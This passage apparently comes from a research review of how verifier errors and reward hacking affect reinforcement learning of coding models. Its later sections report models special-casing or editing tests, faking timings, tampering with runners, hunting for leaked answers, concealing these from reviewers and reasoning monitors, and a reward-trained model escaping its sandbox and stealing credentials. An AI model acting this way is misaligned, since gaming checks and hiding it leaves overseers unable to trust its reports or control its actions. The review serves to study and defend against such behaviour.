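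Validators and checkers can also contain mistakes. If a model overlooks a rule when writing a validator, the validator will accept invalid inputs. Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. This catches validators that reject valid inputs, but not those that accept invalid ones. They also report that faulty checkers reject correct outputs more often than they accept wrong ones. People make such mistakes too. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an invalid test.

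The expected outputs can also be wrong. HardTestGen obtains them from human-written solutions, and two solutions may share a mistake. Its tests rejected about 8% of the correct programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Strengthening the tests for software repair may make them too strict, so that they reject correct patches. Liu and colleagues told the model writing the tests not to test private functions or details of the reference patch, but they did not run a different correct patch to see whether it passed. They also had little evidence that the new tests caught the intended mistakes. They later added a check that required a specific shortcut to pass the old tests and fail the new ones, but applied it to only 20 tasks.

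### What stronger tests cost to run

Generating tests is cheaper than writing them by hand. He and colleagues paid an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $6,100 for their 26,600 problems. For software repair, the model needed a median of about 30 turns per task and added four or five tests on average. One of the tasks already had 49 tests, so the extra running time should usually be small unless the new tests are slow.

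CodeContests+, a dataset of competition problems, comes in versions that average from 25 to 98 tests per problem. The smallest version had over 80% more problems with accurate tests than the original dataset, and the largest had almost twice as many as the original. Quadrupling the tests therefore increased the number of such problems by only about a tenth. EvalPlus also has a reduced set of tests that catches about as many mistakes as its full set, though it is 47 times smaller and has less than twice as many tests as the original benchmark.

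With an all-or-nothing reward, a runner can stop at the first failure, so the extra tests mainly add time for programs that pass. ByteDance reserves two processor cores for each test. If every test took one second, a program that passed them all would use 50 core-seconds with 25 tests and 196 with 98. In both cases, scoring would cost far less than the trainer.

Wang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, nevertheless describe scoring as a bottleneck in training and say it takes about as much computation as updating the model's parameters. They give no measurements to support this, and the claim is weaker than the one in *DistRS* because updating is only part of the trainer's work. Their scoring cluster has 25,000 processor cores and can run 8,500 tests at once. At the prices assumed earlier, those cores would cost $1,000 an hour, as much as 400 GPUs.

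## What scoring errors do to learning

Better tests cost more to prepare and run, so developers need to know how much harm a wrong reward does. In the earlier example, tests that accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones gave a third of their rewards to wrong programs. A policy can still improve despite such errors, as long as they are random.

### Random errors

Let p again be the policy's chance of writing a correct program, a the rate of false accepts and b the rate of false rejects. Then:

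expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a perfect verifier, the expected reward is p. Errors add a constant, a, which has no effect on GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean. They also multiply p by 1 − a − b, which is the difference between the average reward of a correct program and that of a wrong one. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, this difference falls from 1 to 0.85.

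The table applies this to 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct. The mean reward is 0.135.

| Programs | Number | Reward minus mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 90 | +0.865 | +77.9 |
| Correct and rejected | 10 | −0.135 | −1.4 |
| Wrong and accepted | 45 | +0.865 | +38.9 |
| Wrong and rejected | 855 | −0.135 | −115.4 |

Correct programs get a total of +76.5 and wrong ones −76.5. With perfect tests the totals would be +90 and −90, so the errors leave 85% of the signal and don't change its direction. Training reinforces the 45 wrong programs that passed, but if the errors are random, programs with the same mistake fail 19 times out of 20.

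Learning reverses direction when a + b, the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, exceeds 1. For example, if the verifier accepts 60% of wrong programs and rejects 50% of correct ones, wrong programs receive a higher average reward, and the policy learns to write them.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the loss. In a large group, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs becomes:

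(1 − a − b) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the expected reward. The table shows how much of the error-free signal remains with the same 5% and 10% error rates.

| Policy's chance of success | Signal left without division (%) | Signal left with division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 36 |
| 10% | 85 | 75 |
| 50% | 85 | 85 |
| 90% | 85 | 66 |
| 99% | 85 | 27 |

With perfect tests, a rare success on a hard task gets a very large advantage because the standard deviation of the group's rewards is small. False accepts increase the standard deviation and remove most of that boost. False rejects likewise remove most of the extra penalty for a rare failure on an easy task. Even with these errors, an accepted program never gets a lower advantage than a rejected one in the same group.

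### Speed and end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over many small updates. They treated each attempt at a task as a choice between correct and wrong answers. In its simplest form, their result is:

rate of change of p = learning rate × (1 − a − b) ÷ √(q(1 − q)) × [p(1 − p)]²

Only 1 − a − b can be negative, so its sign determines whether the policy improves. If it is positive and the policy sometimes succeeds, p eventually approaches 1, and verifier errors affect only how quickly it does.

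However, the difference in speed can be very large. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/time² without false rejects, but only 1/time with them. Reducing the remaining mistakes a hundredfold therefore takes 100 times as long with false rejects, compared with 10 times as long without them. In a run of ordinary length, learning this slow would look as if it had levelled off at a lower accuracy.

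The theory also has an exception when training includes a KL penalty, which many developers add to pull the policy back towards its original version. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and its accuracy there is lower when the verifier is noisier.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty, while randomly flipping the test runner's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

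| False accepts (%) | False rejects (%) | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results support the prediction about direction but can't confirm the one about the end point, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

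In the two runs with a value of 0.3, false accepts did slightly more harm than false rejects. The equation predicts this for difficult tasks. At a success rate of 13%, the signal is more than twice as strong with 70% false rejects as with 70% false accepts. Above a success rate of 50%, false rejects weaken the signal more than false accepts do.

### Whether more compute closes the gap

If errors only slow learning down, a developer could use a poor verifier and make up for it with more training. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They checked answers exactly, then flipped some of the rewards, so that some correct answers were marked wrong and some wrong answers were marked correct. They varied each of these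 two error rates from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points and had the policy make 8, 16 or 32 attempts at each question, for a total of 108 runs per model.

They fitted a formula to the results. For the larger model, each doubling of the attempts added 3.4 percentage points to the final accuracy. With both error rates at 40%, the formula puts accuracy 17.8 points below that of an error-free run with the same number of attempts. Going from 8 attempts to 32 recovers about 7 of those points. Recovering all 17.8 points would take about 36 times as many attempts, if the formula held that far outside the tested range.

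In additional runs with 4 to 64 attempts, extra compute sometimes made up for errors. The larger model did better with 64 attempts and 30% errors of each kind than with four attempts and no errors. But using 64 attempts meant generating and scoring 16 times as many rollouts, and the error-free run would also have improved with more attempts.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute can't replace an accurate verifier. Their experiment supports this for realistic budgets but doesn't refute the theory. They used a KL penalty, and the theory predicts a lower end point when there is one. They also varied the number of attempts per question but always trained for one pass through the data. They ran each setting only once.

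Their other conclusion, that false rejects do more harm than false accepts, is weaker. In the formula for the larger model, a 30% rate of either error alone raises the predicted accuracy by about 8 points. This benefit may not be real, because the formula uses a simple curve that would produce such a rise even if accuracy stayed level at first and then dropped steeply. The formula is therefore a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of error.

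The effect of random errors also depends on whether they fall on whole groups or individual rollouts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each. They flipped every test result in either a random 10% of groups or a random 10% of individual rollouts. The best validation reward was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with group errors and 0.864 with rollout errors, though the last figure comes from only two runs.

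Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so on average the update keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the groups are flipped. Uniform groups probably explain part of the difference. If all eight programs in a group are correct, flipping every verdict leaves the rewards equal, and the group still has no effect on the update. Flipping only one verdict gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65. At a 10% error rate, 57% of such groups would contain at least one flipped verdict.

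Tolerance of scoring errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

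### Errors that depend on the output

A test suite's mistakes are rarely random. The faulty `largest` function, which starts from 0, passes the same four tests every time. Suppose the 45 accepted programs in the earlier table all contain the same mistake, which the tests never catch. The error rates are the same as before, but each of these programs now gets +0.865 every time the policy writes it. The average correct program gets less (+0.765) because the tests reject some correct programs.

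As training continues, the policy therefore writes the undetected mistake more often, and the false-accept rate rises. If it later writes 500 correct programs and 500 wrong ones, 400 of them with this mistake, the tests accept 80% of the wrong programs, up from 5% at the start. Of the predictors that Milikic and colleagues tried in place of Lean, the one that used the least compute followed the same pattern and accepted nearly every invalid proof by the end of training.

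In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and content-dependent scoring errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answer is always known, so they could track true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With a perfect verifier, each model's accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on training |
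|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

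The policy can learn to avoid false rejects. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False accepts reward the policy without requiring it to improve. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, which left little difference in reward to learn from.

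The two keywords had different effects because the model habitually used them in different kinds of answers. To earn the "Certainly" reward, the model added the word to otherwise normal working. To earn the "python" reward, it wrote code that it could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% without scoring errors. In runs with other phrases, the damage depended on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

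The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the models turned out. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse. They think the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Using an exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to keep the models improving where they had previously stopped. The models kept the habit that triggered the false accept but combined it with correct reasoning. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier on every second step.

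Policies also exploit such errors when nobody has planted them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with a language-model judge ended up answering "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Some false accepts do less harm. In another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems.

### Seven degraded verifiers

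*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares more realistic faults, using a task in which a program can score both the answer and the reasons given for it. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

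The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the model cites. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues weakened this exact verifier in seven ways and trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each version. The exact verifier also scored every rollout, but the training algorithm did not use those scores. Before this training, the model's true score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731. In the table, "wrong preferences" is how often a verifier gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Where two scores appear, they are from separate runs.

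| Verifier | Fault | Wrong preferences (%) | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 2–4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 9 | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Related features count as the same | 3 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Each feature may switch between cited and not cited | 4 | 0.821 |
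| Noise, 15% | As above | 14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 31 | 0.641 |
| Decision only | The reasons don't count | 50 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant features carry no penalty | 13 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | The cited features only have to settle the decision | 21 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The outdated rules and the judge did no measurable harm, and the coarse categories did little harm. These verifiers usually ranked explanations correctly even when their scores were wrong, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking. The judge's result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that judges are generally safe.

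Training with the recall and sufficiency verifiers led the model to pad its explanations. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model already got nearly every decision right. All the rewards in a group were therefore the same, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

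Noise did as much damage as padding once it reached 15% per feature, which with ten features affects about 80% of rollouts. With a less stable training method, the same noise reduced the true score to 0.083.

Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless report that, for the same share of wrong preferences, verifiers that overrate explanations do 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrate them. This figure depends on an adjustment for steps that produced no update. Without the adjustment, the table shows no clear difference. The average with the recall verifier was 0.18 below the exact verifier's, with 13% wrong preferences, and the average with 15% noise was about 0.21 below, with 14%.

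The runs differ more clearly in the scores a developer would see during training. On the held-out cases, the first sufficiency run scored 0.940 by its own verifier but 0.667 by the exact one. The noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones. A developer would probably investigate the noisy run but might release the padded model.

A second implementation reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trained parameters did not explain the gap.

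### Which errors to fix first

These experiments support reducing the false accepts that the policy can learn to cause before reducing random noise. Such false accepts can become more common with every training step while the reported reward keeps rising. Random noise also does harm, as the 15% runs show, but it doesn't grow as the policy adapts, and extra rollouts can offset some of it.

Random errors are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. If unstable tests reject 18% of correct patches, rerunning the failed suites once lowers that to about 3%, provided the failures are independent. But rerunning a test that misses a mistake gives the same wrong result. To correct this kind of error, a developer has to inspect accepted outputs during training, then add a test or use a more exact check on some steps.

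Systematically rejecting correct answers can also affect learning, especially on hard tasks. *TinyV* examined a rule-based mathematics checker that wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, while a language model's review found none to 35%. The remaining 15% of questions had correct answers that the checker missed and that could have provided useful examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a remedy that takes fairly little compute, in which a small language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject.

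The evidence for this order of priorities comes mainly from small models. The controlled experiments described here trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, usually on short tasks and with errors that the researchers added. A larger model may solve more of its tasks, leaving fewer wrong outputs for the verifier to accept, but it may also be better at finding the verifier's faults. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave the small model Phi-3.5-mini more preparatory training, the damage from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.02, which could have been due to chance, to 0.09.

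## How models exploit executable verifiers, and how verifiers are protected

Researchers planted the faults in those experiments and knew where they were. In ordinary training, nobody knows where the faults are, and a policy that can edit files and run commands may also find faults in the programs and machines that run the tests. The table groups such exploits by the part they attack.

| Part attacked | How the exploit earns a reward | Main defences |
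|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gives the expected results for known test cases without doing the task in general | Hidden tests, read-only test files, a second hidden suite |
| Runner | The program that runs the tests reports success whatever the code does | Scoring in a clean sandbox |
| Environment | The agent finds a stored answer or alters files that the verifier relies on | Removing stored answers, restricting network access |
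| Measurement | The timer misses some of the work | Checks on the timed run |

Altering a specification, which Ma and colleagues' audit looks for in Dafny programs, is also an attack on the environment.

### Answers fitted to the tests

On an ordinary task, a program that returns stored answers is hard to distinguish from a correct one because both pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, therefore made tasks that no correct program can pass. They had a language model alter the tests of existing tasks in one of two ways. In a one-off task, it changed the expected result of a single test. For example, a test might require a program to classify 7 as not prime. In a conflicting task, it kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result. Any program that passes has departed from the specification, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

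They made both versions of 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For the repair tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the reference patch or an empty patch could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. The instructions told the agents to prioritize the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any contradiction.

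GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents added a special case for the altered test, and others edited the test itself. A few wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting repair tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

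In some of the repair tasks, the alteration broke the test file. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the tasks but excluded 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Some of the broken files no longer compiled.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also tried two defences. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also deprived the agents of feedback, and they solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from benefiting from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing, but the other three cheating methods still worked. Neither defence requires much extra execution, since the verifier only has to put the right test files in place before it runs them.

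Tests that are already public can't be hidden, so the verifier in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs a second suite made by modifying the public one. For software that implements the Ethereum blockchain, for example, the modified tests use different account balances and computing limits, so a program with the published results hard-coded fails. The verifier also includes tests that a program can pass only by stopping with an error, which catches an interpreter whose checks never raise one.

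With an all-or-nothing reward, only programs that pass the first test suite go on to a second. A second suite of the same size doubles the running time for those programs. But if developers derive it from the first, both suites will probably miss the same mistakes.

### False reports of success

The test runner can report wrong results even when the tests are good. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, deliberately built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making the test framework report every test as a pass. This shows that the benchmark could be exploited, but not that models exploit it this way on their own.

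Scoring in a clean sandbox removes changes the agent made to the machine, but not exploits in the files it submits. The verifier in *Multi-step SWE* therefore also rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can neither write the reward nor read the expected outputs. It ends all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. A submission earns zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than should, or if scoring exceeds its time limit.

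These precautions can take longer than the tests themselves. In the SWE-MiniSandbox experiments, preparing a second Docker sandbox for each rollout could have raised scoring time from 15 seconds to 104, although caching would reduce the increase. Rebuilding a large project for every rollout can take even longer.

A clean sandbox also can't reproduce everything an agent leaves behind. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) stopped each agent's container, copied out its files and ran hidden checks on the copy in new containers. This works for a program but not for a terminal task whose result is a running server.

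Agents may also study the scorer itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems.

### Answers left in the environment

Most repair tasks come from public projects, so the correct patch already exists. It may be on the internet, or in a later version of the project that the developers forgot to remove from the sandbox.

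In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for such answers when none are available. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models only sometimes solved, removed all later versions from the project history and blocked the network. Each of nine models attempted every task three times.

On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for the answer. The models first searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and sometimes the whole disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which inspected installed packages on one task about a build failure. Gui considers that ordinary work for such a task.

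Gui counted commands, and some, such as listing installed libraries, can also be ordinary work on other tasks. The agents could only plan a fix, so none of the searches earned a reward. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but records of the finished models can't show how their developers trained them.

Agents searched more on harder tasks, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. These results are compatible because an agent has to understand some of the code to fit a patch to a false test, but not to search for somebody else's patch.

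Blocking the network prevents the simplest kind of lookup, finding the answer online. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When they had internet access, reviewers flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for finding the original source code, even though the instructions prohibited cheating. A network block adds almost no overhead to execution, but developers have to install every package in advance and can't use tasks that need the live internet. Agents can still search the disk for answers or recall a patch from pre-training. Developers can remove answers from the disk, but they have to prepare each image, and agents may still spend part of each rollout searching for answers.

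### Timing that misses the work

A policy rewarded for speed can increase its reward by writing code that only appears faster. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a project that trained a model to write faster GPU code. In the project's first version, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) did some of their work where the timer did not measure it. The measured overall speedup was 18-fold, but much of that came from work the timer missed.

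An exploit like this can quickly become common during training when genuine solutions are rare. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model often called the existing library code instead of writing its own kernel. Its own kernels usually failed, so these substitutes were probably the only rewarded attempts in many groups, and GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success even when it comes from an exploit.

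The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which had more legitimate successes to learn from. The new model still avoided the difficult part of some tasks by writing kernels for the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones to the library. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's ready-made operations. This check takes very little compute, but it also rejects programs that sensibly use the library for one step.

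*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six similar tricks, including kernels that the program never calls and kernels whose results it ignores. The published counts from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, show how varied the exploits can be:

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4 |
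| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3 |
| Doing work that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5 |
| Saving results from the correctness check and reusing them in the timed run | 67 | 1.6 |
| All exploits, including rarer ones | 589 | 14.5 |

The benchmark's developers found these by running checks while the code executed and having a language model read the code. Giving the timed run new inputs and checking its results would catch reused answers, but it takes more time on a reserved GPU. In the CUDA job estimated earlier, a check as long as the original run would raise scoring's GPU time from 11% to 21% of the trainer's. The check also requires deciding how much numerical error to allow, since some programs can legitimately gain speed by using lower precision.

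### Finding exploits before training starts

Developers can look for exploits in a verifier before a policy finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 terminal tasks and found that leading models could exploit 323 of them (16%) from the task description alone. They automated the repairs with three agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle repeats.

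On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The agents in the loop used Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than either attacker. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the repairs reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate only from 39% to 17%. Terminal tasks vary more than GPU kernels, which may explain the smaller reduction.

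Developers do the search once per task, so it adds no execution to each rollout, apart from any slower checks that the fixer introduces. It can't rule out remaining faults in a verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and notes that blocking one exploit can leave others open. Researchers explicitly asked the models in that audit to find hacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would use these exploits unprompted.

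### Ambiguous tasks

Some apparent hacking may be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. In ordinary software work, a test is often more exact than the written request, and a programmer may sensibly follow the test when the two conflict. Training can also encourage models to follow the tests when they require more than the issue mentions, as in some of the tasks Snowflake audited.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification but also said that a task was accepted when all the tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. When Ozer and Nti later added a sentence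 giving the specification priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 attempts.

The *ImpossibleBench* instructions already gave the specification priority, so ambiguity is a weaker explanation for its results. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also varied the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, so much of the cheating on short problems may be due to unclear instructions. But on the conflicting repair tasks, which are larger, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.

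Giving agents an acceptable way to stop, by letting them end a task and ask for human help, worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Ghosh tested the effect of single sentences on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using 60 one-off LiveCodeBench problems:

| Sentence added to the instructions | Impossible tasks passed (of 60) |
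|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The model solved nearly all of the original tasks in every condition. Unlike the last sentence, telling the model that the session is recorded doesn't clarify the task, but it still prevented most of the cheating, so ambiguity alone can't explain the result. Ghosh can't tell whether the notices worked by reminding the model of a norm or by making detection seem likely, and warns that they may stop working under training pressure.

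The agents' silence also counts against an innocent explanation, because a programmer who had chosen between conflicting instructions in good faith would normally say so. In Ozer and Nti's registered experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. In Ghosh's main study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 special cases until asked for a final report, when they admitted all of them.

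Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment but passed 43% of the one-off problems in Ghosh's. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on particular tasks with particular instructions. The training algorithm reinforces a special case that earns reward, whether or not the model intended to cheat.

### Reviewing rollouts that score well

Any pass on an impossible task is cheating, but on ordinary tasks somebody has to inspect the successful rollouts to judge whether they were honest. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reviewed passes on SWE-bench Pro and classed 36 of 49 by Claude Fable 5 and 71 of 104 by GPT-5.6 Sol as violations. Later models from the same companies had much lower rates, with 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra, so greater ability does not inevitably lead to high rates of cheating.

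Counting such passes as successes can badly distort a result. METR (2026) estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

Language models do most of this reviewing, with mixed success. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on repair tasks. Some agents had described departures from the specification as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this. Ghosh's reviewer caught all 55 cheating rollouts and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. However, the tasks were single functions, and the reviewer came from the same model family as the agents. In *ProgramBench*, nine reviewing models disagreed on 40–57% of the stronger models' tasks.

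Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewarded rollouts are hacks, and the reviewer catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 2.5% of honest rollouts. The reviewer removes 30 hacks and about 24 honest rollouts. The share of hacks among the remaining rewarded rollouts falls from 5% to about 2%.

Only rollouts that pass need a review. If 30% pass and each review is half as long as the rollout, reviewing adds 15% to the tokens written, not counting the tokens the reviewer reads. The reviewer also needs a complete record of the agent's actions. In three of Ghosh's rollouts, the agent changed a test, ran it and then restored it, so the final files showed no sign of the change. Ghosh logged every tool call in a signed record stored outside the sandbox, where the agent could not alter it.

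A model's reasoning can help reveal cheating, but it is often missing or uninformative. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. Using the reasoning in the reward can make it even less informative. Ghosh cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained too hard against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intentions while it continued to hack.

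During training, developers can drop a flagged rollout from the update, so that it has no effect on the policy, or penalise it, which makes the same behaviour less likely. *Steering RL training* found that penalties reduced hacking more than dropping did, but also harmed coding performance more when the reviewer was inaccurate, presumably because they penalised legitimate solutions. Some models learned to exploit the reviewer's flaws.

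### What else a policy learns from hacking

Ghosh cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that hacks learned in production coding environments can lead to broader misbehaviour.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew could be hacked, to approximate a training run by a developer who had not invested in preventing hacking.

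The model learned to hack its reward in training and then behaved much worse elsewhere. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. It would tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or misconduct would not earn a high score, so ordinary tests of behaviour would have missed most of the problem. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

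The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that hacking in training may have contributed to recent real incidents. But their comparison can't fully separate the effect of hacking from the effect of a large amount of further reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a second model trained for as long on the same tasks with their faults repaired.

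Another kind of defence tries to limit what the policy learns from hacks that do earn rewards. Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, changes the training instructions to ask for the unwanted behaviour explicitly, for example by telling the model to hard-code answers to the tests. This is meant to teach the model to hack when told to, rather than in general. In four experiments where models learned from fixed examples, it reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of ability. It requires no extra code execution. In the reinforcement-learning experiments in *Steering RL training*, however, it protected only modestly against learning to hack and reduced performance somewhat, and results varied widely between runs.
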